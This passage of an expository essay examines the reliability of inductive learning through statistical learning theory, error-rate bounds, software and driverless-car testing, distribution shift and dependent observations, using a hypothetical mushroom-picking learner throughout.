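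Mayo first replies that Howson has misapplied the severity requirement. In her example of breast cancer screening, benign conditions may often cause abnormal results, so an abnormal result is not a severe test of the claim that a woman has cancer. It supports only the weaker claim that she is not free of breast disease. But gsganden (2011) points out in *Mayo's Reasons for Rejecting Premise 4 of Howson's Argument* that this answer depends on the example, since Howson could stipulate a disease for which no milder condition is likely to cause a false positive.

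Mayo grants that Howson could also use the argument against the weaker claim, and says that the disagreement is then about aims. If an abnormal result occurs in 1 per cent of healthy women and in virtually all women with cancer, and 1 woman in 2,000 has cancer, a woman with an abnormal result still has only about a 5 per cent chance of having it. Mayo complains that a laboratory following Howson's reasoning would declare her healthy, and could never report signs of cancer in anyone. This is not quite fair to Howson's side, because a doctor who reasons with base rates can regard the rise from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 20 as ample reason for a further scan without believing that the woman has cancer.

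Mayo also gives a better reply, which is that her methods are meant for questions where no base rate is available. If we know how often a hypothesis of this kind is true, we should use that frequency. Dethier agrees. The founders of classical statistics and present-day textbooks distinguish testing a hypothesis about a population from calculating the probability that a randomly chosen person is ill when the rate of illness is known. Howson's example is such a calculation, so it does not show that classical testing is unsound.

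The philosopher Peter Achinstein objects that passing a severe test gives us no good reason to believe a hypothesis unless it also makes the hypothesis probable. Dethier answers with the example of a lottery. Someone who holds one of 10,000 tickets can be 99.99 per cent sure that it will lose, but many philosophers deny that he knows this, because he would believe the same thing if he held the winning ticket. Knowledge seems to require that our beliefs depend on the facts, and severity measures something like this dependence. But Dethier treats this dependence as only one requirement for knowledge. A learner who is about to eat a mushroom has good reason to care how likely her rule is to be wrong, however severely she has tested it.

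Base rates can mislead too. In another of Mayo's examples, as Dethier tells it, a student named Isaac passes a college-readiness test that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. He comes from a poor town with underfunded schools, where only one resident in a thousand is ready. The arithmetic is the same as for the disease, so Isaac's chance of being ready would be less than 2 per cent, and taking the test would have had little point. Mayo objects that nobody picked Isaac at random from the town, and that the figure describes his neighbours, not him. Dethier doubts that this will persuade committed Bayesians, who can reply that poor assumptions aren't a flaw in the theory of inference people use them with.

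A learned rule seems more like Isaac than like the randomly chosen patient, because the white-gill rule was not drawn from a set of rules in which somebody has counted the good ones. For this reason Spanos (2010), who defends Mayo's position, says that frequentist testing attaches no probabilities to hypotheses. The 0.6 per cent and the 37 per cent in the calculation above then show only what would follow from different assumptions, and the learner may have no way to choose between them. But she still can't conclude, as she originally did, that there is only a 0.6 per cent chance that her rule is bad.

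### A reliable method and a credible result

Sterkenburg (2024) explains in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that, on the frequentist reading, the guarantee concerns a learning method, and its probability is taken over all the samples the learner might have drawn. It does not give her a probability that her own rule is right. If δ is 1 per cent, the method avoids a bad outcome for at least 99 per cent of those samples, weighted by how likely they are. Once she has collected her mushrooms, her sample is either representative or not, and she cannot tell which from the guarantee.

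A very reliable method can still produce results that nobody should believe. Suppose a learner writes down one rule, adopts it if it survives 20 observations, and otherwise adopts none. In the coin-toss world, the learner will adopt a bad rule only about once in every million uses of this method, but every rule the learner adopts will be bad. The one-in-a-million risk is a share of all uses, including the vast majority in which the learner ends up with no rule.

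The same goes for the guarantee for learners who choose the candidate with the fewest mistakes. Sterkenburg states that the chosen rule will probably do nearly as well as the best candidate. In the coin-toss world, though, a rule that is wrong half the time is as good as any other.

Mayo also wants more than low error rates in the long run. She concedes that classical statistics can seem to permit counterintuitive inferences if it is read strictly, so that only those rates matter. She intends severity as a way to judge what a particular result indicates. Harman and Kulkarni, as Zhao describes them, have a more modest aim. They use learning theory to specify when a method of induction is reliable, and leave aside the strongest version of Hume's problem.

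If at least 99 per cent of samples lead to a good outcome, and the learner has no reason to expect an unusual one, she can be 99 per cent confident before her first walk that she will not end up with a badly wrong rule. Williams reasoned the same way about the barrel of red balls. After the walks, she also knows that a rule has survived. If she had expected good rules to be common, she can now be even more confident in this one, but if she had thought them extremely rare, she should suspect that it survived by luck.

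## What counts as badly wrong, and what counts as being exposed

If good rules are common enough, the learner can be confident that her surviving rule isn't badly wrong, but only in the sense that its error rate is low. In everyday speech, people also call a hypothesis badly wrong if its few mistakes do great harm, or if it gives a false account of what causes the observations. The white-gill rule could have both faults and still be right about almost every mushroom in the woods.

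Checking mushrooms as they turn up is a poor way to find either fault. A fatal mistake counts as only one disagreement with the expert, and a rule that gives the right answer for the wrong reason produces no disagreement at all.

### Rare mistakes that do great harm

The deadly webcap has rusty-brown gills, so the white-gill rule classifies it as edible. Suppose one in 100,000 mushrooms in these woods is a deadly webcap, and the rule makes no other mistakes. The probability that it classifies 10,000 mushrooms in a row correctly is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90 per cent. The learner would have to check about 69,000 mushrooms for an even chance of finding the mistake, and about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If she had chosen the rule from a million candidates because it fitted the mushrooms she checked, she would need about 1.7 million under the survival bound.

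She can take harm into account by lowering her tolerance. Suppose she rates the harm of a lost meal as 1 and of a death as 10,000, and wants the average harm to be no more than 0.01 per mushroom. No single mistake does more than 10,000 in harm, so a rule that exceeds this average must be wrong more than once in a million mushrooms. A tolerance of one in a million therefore protects her, but testing even a rule written down in advance then takes about three million observations. The argument covers harmful mistakes only indirectly, by requiring enough observations to find very rare mistakes.

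### What a perfect record shows

Often a tester has seen no failures so far and wants to know how high the error rate could still be. By what statisticians call the *rule of three*, after n cases without a failure the error rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence.

The rule follows from the survival formula. When the error rate p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), which is about 5 per cent when pn is 3. A hypothesis with an error rate above 3/n therefore has a probability of about 95 per cent or more of failing at least once in n tests. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

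The limit is 3 per cent after 100 mushrooms and 0.03 per cent after 10,000, which is still 30 times the rule's real error rate in the webcap example. As with severe tests, the 95 per cent is not the probability that this hypothesis's error rate is below the limit.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do calculate a probability of that kind, for a computer program that has run for some time without failing. They imagine an observer who initially knows nothing about the failure rate, and represent this ignorance by a particular prior distribution. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give the program a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without one. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only one chance in eleven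 of running for another 10,000. An observer who starts with strong grounds for trusting the program can be more optimistic, but that confidence comes mostly from those grounds rather than from the test.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers face these limits when a failure could kill many people. A commonly quoted requirement for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is reasonable, because at exactly that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But their ignorant observer would need to see a program run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

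In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would have to wait, on average, just to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait would be more than a million years with a single copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

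Repairing the program after each failure doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that testing is least likely to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

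Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made similar calculations for driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Less perfect records require longer tests, and more common kinds of failure require shorter ones:

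| What the test has to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

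The last row gives the distance a fleet that really is 20 per cent safer would have to drive to have an 80 per cent chance of passing the test. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone, before release, that their cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

A later paper, *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), criticises estimates in the billions of miles because they use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes another method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula for a record without failures. It has only limited relevance to the figure of 11 billion, because a fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers would cause about 99 deaths over that distance, and the normal distribution is a fair approximation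 for numbers that large.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, nearly as far as the shortest of the distances for deaths. It reports that its cars had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and estimates that human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58. This difference is large enough to be statistically significant over far fewer than 11 billion miles, but it doesn't establish a rate for deaths alone, which are much rarer than serious injuries. An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68 per cent fewer crashes of all reportable kinds over about 50 million miles.

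Waymo collected this evidence by putting driverless cars into service, so it doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release. If failures are very rare, ordinary use may be the only source of enough cases, and the system's first users then bear the risk of finding its mistakes.

### Looking for rare cases on purpose

A tester who can't wait for rare cases may be able to seek them out. Suppose that one mushroom in 1,000 has brown gills, that 1 per cent of these are deadly webcaps, and that the white-gill rule makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is again one in 100,000. If she tests the rule only on brown-gilled mushrooms, she needs 299 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding a mistake. If she tests it on mushrooms of all kinds, she needs about 300,000.

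To save this effort, she has to know in advance that the danger lies in brown-gilled mushrooms. If the rule were wrong only about pink-gilled mushrooms, she could test any number of brown-gilled ones without finding a mistake. Her specimens also have to be typical of brown-gilled mushrooms in the woods. If she bought them at a market where someone had already removed the webcaps, the rule would pass her test.

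To turn a good result into an error rate for the whole woods, she also needs to know how common brown-gilled mushrooms are. If the rule is right about all 299, its error rate on brown-gilled mushrooms is at most about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Since they make up one mushroom in 1,000, mistakes about them affect at most about one mushroom in 100,000. That limit would be too low if they were more common than she thought, or became more common later. The test also doesn't show how the rule does on the other 999 mushrooms in every 1,000.

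Engineers outside software often know which conditions make failure more likely. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will probably hold 50, so a few tests with heavy loads can replace many with ordinary traffic. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this rarely works for software. Software usually has no single quantity like weight that makes every failure more likely, and a small change in the input can produce a completely different output. Failures come from "specific, non-obvious combinations of events". Stress testing can help programmers find faults, but it doesn't show how reliable the program will be in normal use.

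Another approach is to test ordinary cases faster than they would occur in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the average wait for the first failure falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. But a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time.

### A false theory that makes the right predictions

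Suppose the learner explains her rule by saying that the white pigment in the gills is the poison. In fact the poison is colourless, and the species that produce it happen to have white gills. Both explanations lead her to reject the same mushrooms on every walk. The false explanation therefore has the same error rate as the true one, and more walks won't help her decide between them.

She could find out which explanation is right by extracting the pigment in a laboratory and testing whether it is poisonous. The two explanations give the same predictions for the mushrooms she picks but different ones for this experiment. The survival bound doesn't cover the experiment, because it applies only to cases from the source that supplied her observations.

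In other cases, no experiment could expose the error. Isaac Newton believed in absolute space, through which the solar system as a whole must be either moving or at rest. But according to his laws of motion, every planet and measuring instrument behaves the same way whether the whole system is at rest or moving at any constant velocity. One astronomer might add to Newton's laws the claim that the solar system is at rest, and another that it is moving at 100 kilometres a second. They will make the same predictions about every observation, even though at least one of them is wrong.

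Philosophers call such theories *empirically equivalent*, and disagree about whether we can have good reason to believe one and not another. Many scientific realists say we can, for instance if one explains the observations better. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who discussed the Newtonian example, holds that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is right about everything observable.

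The survival argument can't settle this dispute. Learning theory represents a hypothesis by its predictions, so two theories that always make the same predictions count as one hypothesis. If the argument succeeds, it gives the learner reason to expect her theory to keep predicting well, but not to believe its account of unobservable things. That may be enough if she only wants to avoid poisonous mushrooms, but scientists usually claim much more when they say they have discovered what causes a disease.

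### What it takes to expose a mistake

A case exposes a hypothesis if the hypothesis gives a definite prediction, a trustworthy observation contradicts it, and the learner can't reasonably blame the contradiction on anything else.

"White-gilled mushrooms are often poisonous" isn't definite enough to be exposed as wrong, because a harmless white-gilled mushroom doesn't contradict it. A rule is also harder to expose if it seldom makes a prediction. Suppose a rule makes a prediction for only one mushroom in ten, and 5 per cent of its predictions are wrong. Each mushroom then has only a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it, so the learner needs about 920 mushrooms for a 99 per cent chance of finding a mistake. She would need only 90 if the rule made a prediction for every mushroom.

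Trustworthy observations can be harder to obtain than predictions. Butler and Finelli note that a tester has to check whether each of a program's outputs is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible. But Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), write that other doubts then become more important, such as whether testers can fully trust the simulation equipment and the "oracle", which judges the outputs. They mention a proposed British nuclear reactor whose protection system may fail at most once in a billion demands. To show this by the rule of three, a tester would need about three billion simulated demands without a failure. If the oracle had missed even one failure, the calculated upper limit on the failure rate would be too low.

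Even car crashes are hard to count consistently. According to IIHS, people report only about half of all crashes, whereas until 2025 companies with self-driving cars had to report incidents as minor as a scraped undercarriage. After removing duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, its researchers had 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on. They judged that a person would probably have reported only 22 per cent of these to the police. Without correcting for this difference, a comparison of reported crashes would have made the self-driving cars look far worse than they were.

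The most serious problem arises when the observations contain the same mistakes as the hypothesis. If the mushroom expert also relies on the white-gill rule, he will call every webcap edible, and the learner's rule will match his answers every time. She can then conclude only that her rule predicts the expert's answers well.

### When some observations are wrong

Random mistakes are easier to deal with. Suppose the expert's assistant records the wrong answer for 10 per cent of the mushrooms, regardless of their kind. A perfect rule will disagree with 10 per cent of the records. Its chance of agreeing with all of the first 44 is less than 1 per cent, so a learner who drops every rule that disagrees with a record will almost certainly drop the perfect one.

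A rule with a 5 per cent error rate disagrees with 14 per cent of the records. For 4.5 per cent of mushrooms (0.05 × 0.90), the rule is wrong and the record is right. For another 9.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.10), the rule is right and the record is wrong. If both are wrong about a yes-or-no question, they agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the rule's mistake.

The learner now has to distinguish a disagreement rate of 14 per cent from one of 10 per cent. With about 1,400 mushrooms, the perfect rule will disagree with about 140 records and the other rule with about 196. If she accepts a rule only when it disagrees with at most 166 records, she has about a 1 per cent chance of rejecting the perfect rule and about a 1 per cent chance of accepting the other. If she tolerates a 5 per cent chance of each mistake, about 700 mushrooms are enough. Without the assistant's errors, 90 would have been enough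 to keep each risk to no more than about 1 per cent.

If a fraction η of the records are wrong, a rule with error rate ε disagrees with a fraction η + ε(1 − 2η) of them. A perfect rule disagrees with a fraction η, so the gap between the two is ε(1 − 2η), which shrinks as the records get worse. If 40 per cent of the records are wrong, a rule with a 5 per cent error rate disagrees with 41 per cent of them and a perfect rule with 40 per cent, and the learner needs about 52,000 mushrooms to tell the two rules apart with the same 1 per cent risks. If half are wrong, the records contain no information about which rule is better.

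These calculations assume she knows how often the assistant makes mistakes. If she doesn't, a rule that disagrees with 14 per cent of the records could be an imperfect rule with a fairly careful assistant or a perfect rule with a more careless one. If she has both rules, she can avoid this problem by comparing them directly. They differ on only 5 per cent of mushrooms, and on those the record matches the perfect rule nine times out of ten. If she waits for five such cases and chooses the rule that matches most of the records, she will choose the wrong one less than 1 per cent of the time. This takes about 100 mushrooms on average. She needs far more only if she has no better rule to compare hers with.

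### Blaming something else

Even if the expert and his assistant are reliable, the learner can deny that a contradiction counts against her rule. Suppose the expert tells her that a white-gilled mushroom is edible. She might say that he has misidentified it, or that its gills are really cream. Her prediction depended on the rule and on assumptions about the expert, the light and what counts as white. The contradiction shows that at least one of these is wrong, but she can't tell which by logic alone.

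The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850, Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem argued that the experiment refuted only the whole group of assumptions behind the prediction, so a physicist could in principle keep the idea that light consists of particles and change another assumption. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that we can keep any statement, whatever happens, if we change our other beliefs drastically enough. This difficulty is now called the *Duhem–Quine problem*.

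When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to keep the theory and blame another assumption. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained the irregularity with a new theory of gravity. Both of Le Verrier's proposals were reasonable because each led to a new prediction that astronomers could check.

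Excuses that lead to no further prediction weaken the test. If the learner explains away nine out of ten contradictions, she again needs about 920 mushrooms instead of 90 to expose a rule with a 5 per cent error rate. If she explains away every contradiction, her rule is certain to survive, like the rule she made by memorising mushrooms.

The proof of the survival bound avoids the problem by assuming that every disagreement eliminates the hypothesis. A learner can come close to meeting this condition if she decides before her walks which other assumptions she is willing to change. Suppose there are 1,000 possible sets of these assumptions, and each rule gives definite predictions when combined with any of them. She then has 1,000 times as many candidates, and with a tolerance of 5 per cent she needs about 138 more mushrooms. The bound now applies to each rule together with its assumptions,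 so a good record supports the combination and not the rule alone.

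## The assumption that tests and later cases come from the same source

A rule that has passed a demanding test with trustworthy answers can still fail when the learner uses it elsewhere. The same-source assumption rules this out by requiring that the mix of cases stay the same between testing and use, that the right answer for each kind of case stay the same, and that each case turn up independently of the others. Any of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

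### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose webcaps make up 0.1 per cent of the mushrooms in the learner's home woods. The white-gill rule always classifies them as edible and makes no other mistakes, so it has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of being right about 100 mushrooms in a row. If she then moves to a spruce forest where half the mushrooms are webcaps, the rule will be wrong half the time.

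The survival bound still holds, because it covered only mushrooms from the home woods. Bartlett and Williamson (1991), in *Investigating the Distribution Assumptions in the Pac Learning Model*, argue that the standard theory is too strict because it requires a method to work for every possible source, including very strange ones. They also argue that it is too lenient because it assumes the source never changes between training and use, which they call unrealistic.

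A limit on how much the mix can change is enough to restore a guarantee. Suppose no kind of mushroom is more than C times as common in the new forest as at home. The rule's error rate in either place is the combined share of the kinds it gets wrong. Moving to the forest multiplies each of those shares by at most C, so it multiplies their total by at most C:

Error rate in use ≤ C × error rate in testing

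In the webcap example C is 500, and the rule's error rate rises by exactly that factor, from 0.1 to 50 per cent.

To keep the error rate in the new forest to 5 per cent, the learner has to test at home with a tolerance of 5 per cent divided by C. If C is 2, a rule written down in advance has to classify 182 mushrooms correctly instead of 90. If C is 500, it has to classify about 46,000 correctly, and a learner who chooses among 2²⁰ candidates needs about 185,000 observations instead of 370. If the forest contains a species that doesn't grow at home, no value of C is large enough, and no amount of testing at home will reveal a mistake about that species.

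Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound that does allow for new kinds of case. In words, it is:

Error rate in use ≤ error rate in testing + difference between the mixes + share of cases whose right answer has changed

The difference between the mixes is the largest gap between how common any group of cases is in testing and how common it is in use. The published theorem adds twice this gap, but adding it once is enough. If 3 per cent of the forest's mushrooms belong to a new species and the others occur in the same proportions as at home, the error rate rises by at most 3 percentage points. The limit based on C is better when a familiar kind becomes somewhat more common. Suppose the rule's error rate at home is 0.5 per cent, and one kind goes from 10 to 20 per cent of all mushrooms while the others become rarer. C is then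 2, so multiplying by it gives a limit of 1 per cent, while adding the difference gives 10.5 per cent.

The learner can't reliably estimate the largest gap from a sample, because there are too many possible groups of mushrooms. Ben-David and colleagues therefore consider only groups of mushrooms on which two of her candidates disagree. If her candidate set has limited capacity, she can estimate these gaps by collecting mushrooms in the new forest, even without an expert to identify them. But this version of the bound has another term, the lowest combined error rate that any single candidate achieves in the two places. She can't measure that without some right answers from the new forest. If no candidate does well in both places, a candidate's good record at home is weak evidence that it will do well in the new forest.

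A better learning method would not remove this difficulty. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove this with an example that can be restated in terms of mushrooms. Suppose the learner considers only rules of the form "edible if it weighs less than a certain amount". Every mushroom at home weighs an odd number of milligrams and is poisonous, and every mushroom in the forest weighs an even number and is edible. The weights are spread evenly over the same range in both places, so none of her rules can be used to distinguish the two populations. Whether a mushroom of a given weight is edible does not depend on where it grows. But the rule "no mushroom is edible" is right about every mushroom at home and wrong about every mushroom in the forest.

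She would have had exactly the same evidence if the forest mushrooms had been poisonous too. So whatever method she uses, there is at least one version of the forest in which her rule has at least a one-half probability of being wrong about at least half the mushrooms.

### When the right answers change

The paddy straw mushroom, which is popular in much of Asia, looks very much like the death cap when both are young. Some immigrants to North America who had safely picked the paddy straw mushroom in Asia have fallen ill after mistaking death caps for it. Their rule for recognising edible mushrooms had been right for years, and no further testing in Asia could have shown them that it would fail in North America.

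Whether this is a change in the right answers or in the mix depends on how we describe the mushrooms. If we classify them by appearance, the right answers change, because the same description fits an edible mushroom in one place and a deadly one in the other. If we classify them by species, only the mix changes, since each species is equally poisonous in both places. A description that included everything relevant to whether a mushroom is poisonous would have the same right answer everywhere, unless chemistry changed. But a learner who uses ten visible features leaves out a lot that may differ from place to place.

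Ben-David and colleagues describe a spam filter trained on current users' email, which its makers want to adapt for a new user. Everyone gets a different mix of email, but people mostly agree about what is spam. If the new user disagrees with the others on 2 per cent of her messages, this adds at most 2 percentage points to the filter's error rate. Right answers can also change over time, and Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle is about hypotheses that predict such a change at a particular date.

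A learner who knows that the mix has changed might give more weight to observations of kinds common in the new place. This is called reweighting, and it can make the learner's rule less accurate if the right answers have changed too. In an example from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, again retold with mushrooms, most mushrooms at home are edible, a band of fairly heavy ones is poisonous, and the very heaviest are edible. The learner again considers only rules that set a maximum weight. The best such rule at home rejects both the fairly heavy and the heaviest mushrooms. In the new forest only the heaviest kind grows, so the home rule rejects every mushroom there, while reweighting leads the learner to accept them all. Accepting them is right if the heaviest kind is edible there too, but wrong if it is poisonous.

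### When observations depend on each other

Suppose someone wants to estimate what share of ravens are black, and looks at 100 ravens from related flocks. Relatives tend to have the same colour, so the second raven adds less information than the first. If the correlation between each pair of ravens is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always the same, the 100 ravens provide about as much information as two independent ones.

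The reliability of an average depends on its variance, which measures how much the average would differ from one sample to another. If a single observation has variance v, the average of n independent observations has variance v/n. If each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is nv for the individual observations plus n(n − 1)ρv for the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

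v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

If every pair among n observations has correlation ρ, their average has the same variance as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent observations. For 100 ravens with a correlation of 0.5, that is 100/50.5, or about 1.98 independent observations. A million ravens from the same flocks, with the same correlation, would still be equivalent to slightly less than two.

An observer should therefore look at more flocks rather than more ravens from the same flocks. The textbook chapter *The Urn Model* compares such cluster sampling to drawing large marbles that each contain many small ones. If the observer takes ten ravens from each of ten unrelated flocks, and the correlation within a flock is 0.5, the 100 ravens give about as much information as 18 independent ones. With the same correlation, 100 ravens taken two each from 50 flocks give about as much as 67.

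These figures apply to estimating a proportion. The chance that a bad hypothesis survives depends on more than the correlation. Suppose that 5 per cent of ravens are white and the hypothesis is "all ravens are black". Suppose also that there is an even chance that the flocks are so closely related that all their ravens are the same colour, and that otherwise each raven's colour is independent. The correlation is again 0.5, but the hypothesis has about a 48 per cent chance of surviving 100 ravens, compared with 0.6 per cent if all the colours were independent. Looking at more ravens from these flocks can never bring that chance below 47.5 per cent.

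Complete independence isn't always necessary. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) lists weaker conditions that theorists have studied, such as "mixing", which roughly means that cases far enough apart in time are nearly independent. If mushrooms from the same walk tend to be alike but those from walks a month apart are nearly unrelated, the learner can still rely on her record, as long as she counts each walk, rather than each mushroom, as one test.

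Bayesian statisticians often replace independence with *exchangeability*, the assumption that the order of the observations doesn't affect their probability. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Learning and Projectibility*, writes that this assumption works badly in a natural environment, where animals must adapt what they have learned to changing conditions. Under exchangeability, an animal learns as much about today's berries from one it ate ten years ago as from one it ate yesterday. An animal in a changing habitat does better if it gives recent experience more weight.

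### When the learner sees only some of the cases

Aaronson illustrates PAC learning with a bank that uses people's credit histories to predict whether they will default on a loan. A real bank finds out whether its prediction was right only if it lends the money. If it refuses everyone without a permanent job, it will never discover that many of them would have repaid. The bank's prediction rule determines which outcomes the bank observes, so the bank can't detect when it has wrongly predicted a default.

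The mushroom learner would have the same problem if she had no expert and could test her rule only by eating the mushrooms it approved. Suppose the rule rejects 30 per cent of mushrooms, a third of those it rejects are edible, and all those it approves are harmless. Its error rate is then 10 per cent, but she will never see it make a mistake.

She can solve this by having an expert check some of the rejected mushrooms. If he checks a random tenth of them, each mushroom she picks has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a mistake in the rule, so she needs 459 mushrooms for a 99 per cent chance of finding one, compared with 44 if he checked them all. Ben-David and colleagues note that selective observation is closely related to learning from a changed source. Here, the mushrooms whose right answers she learns are a different mix from all the mushrooms she picks. If she learns the answer for at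 least one in ten of every kind, no kind can be more than ten times as common among the mushrooms she picks as in her records, so the limit based on C applies with C = 10. The limit doesn't help if she never learns the answer for some kind.

### Predicting kinds of case that nobody has seen

Aaronson considers the same-source assumption the most serious drawback of the PAC model. The model fits a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not a scientist like Einstein, who made predictions about phenomena unlike anything people had observed. Aaronson takes this point from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that scientists look for explanations with "reach". An explanation has reach if we can use it to predict what would happen in new or imaginary situations, such as the Sun suddenly disappearing.

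The nearest-neighbour rule, a method that learning theorists often study, predicts that a new case will resemble the most similar cases on record. In *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2009) imagines a science built on this rule. It would have no laws or causal models, only "an enormous and ever-growing data bank". Such a science could do well as long as new cases kept resembling old ones, but it would lack the reach to make good predictions about a world without the Sun.

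Valiant partly accepts this limit. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he distinguishes "theory full" predictions, such as those of physics, from "theory less" ones, such as choosing the next word in a sentence. We make most everyday predictions without knowing the rules behind them, and he thinks that learning from many examples explains how we can do this well. He adds that the guarantee applies to the average over many cases and is weak for any single case.

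A prediction about a new kind of case can succeed only if something stays the same when the mix of cases changes completely. The most plausible candidate is the way causes work. Ichien and Cheng (2021) argue that people who learn about causes have to assume causal invariance, which means that some causes operate the same way where people apply their knowledge as where they acquired it. Lecture slides from the Gershman Lab use photographs of cows as an example. Most photographed cows stand on grass, so a program could learn to recognise cows by the grass, and it would fail with a cow on a beach. But a cow in front of the camera appears in the photograph wherever it is standing, so a program that has learned what cows themselves look like should recognise one on a beach.

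Reach requires that the world contain causes that work the same way in old and new situations, and that the learner has found one of them rather than a rule that only matches it in familiar conditions. Newton's theory of gravity shows that the first condition can hold without the second. The theory had great reach, since it applied to falling apples, the Moon, comets and a planet that nobody had yet seen, but gravity is fairly weak in all these cases. Near a black hole, the theory is badly wrong. As far as physicists know, gravity works the same way there as everywhere else, and the theory fails because it only approximates how gravity works.

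One response is to test a hypothesis in many different environments. *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (2022) applies the survival argument to environments instead of single cases, and calculates how many randomly chosen changes in conditions a learned pattern must withstand before it will probably withstand most others. For example, if the learner picks 90 woods at random from all those in a country, a rule that is unreliable in at least 5 per cent of the country's woods has less than a 1 per cent chance of proving reliable in all 90. She therefore has good reason to trust a surviving rule in most of the country's other woods. She still has to assume that the woods she visits later come from the same collection as those she tested, so the same-source assumption now applies to woods instead of mushrooms. The argument doesn't cover a world without the Sun, because such a world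 doesn't belong to any collection that anyone could sample at random.

Aaronson considers a good mathematical theory of learning explanations still an open problem. *Learning Model Successors* (Chang and Bisk, 2025) discusses a narrower problem, in which a learner sees easy cases and then has to handle harder ones, such as adding much longer numbers than those it learned with. Chang and Bisk write that researchers have studied this problem under several names without formally defining it.

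### What a learner can do without a stable source

Some guarantees hold whatever order the cases come in. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, considers a learner who predicts the answer for each case and hears the right answer before the next one. She keeps a list of the candidates that have survived so far and predicts what most of them predict.

Suppose she has 2²⁰ candidates, one of which is always right. Whenever she makes a mistake, at least half of the candidates still on her list were wrong, and she crosses them off. After 20 mistakes, only the candidate that is always right is left, because she never crosses it off. She therefore makes at most 20 mistakes, even if an opponent chooses every case to make her fail.

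This argument requires the right answers to stay the same, since a single candidate has to be right about every case. It also requires that candidate to be on her list from the start, which is a strong form of learnable regularity. It doesn't require independence or a stable mix of cases.

The guarantee's weakness is that nobody can say when the mistakes will come. Littlestone points out that the same case might repeat any number of times before a different one appears. The learner might be right about a million mushrooms of one kind, then move to a new forest and make all 20 mistakes in a week, and one of them could kill her.

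Strevens makes a similar complaint about theories that promise only that a method will find the truth eventually. A passenger about to board an aircraft wants to hear that there is good reason to believe the theory behind its design. Such a promise doesn't provide that reason, because the method may not have found the truth yet.

If the same-source assumption holds, the learner can turn the limit on mistakes into a PAC guarantee, as the course notes *Computational Learning Theory* explain. She changes her prediction rule only after a mistake and stops learning when a rule has been right many times in a row. With at most 20 mistakes, a tolerance of 5 per cent and a δ of 1 per cent, 153 correct predictions in a row are enough. This takes at most 3,060 mushrooms, compared with 370 under the survival bound.

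A learner with an infinite list of candidates can try them in order, moving to the next whenever the current one makes a mistake. If the right candidate is on the list, she will make only finitely many mistakes, but she can't say in advance how many because she doesn't know how far down it is. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) explains that earlier theorems covered only candidate sets that can be listed this way, and gives an exact condition for when inductive inference is possible.

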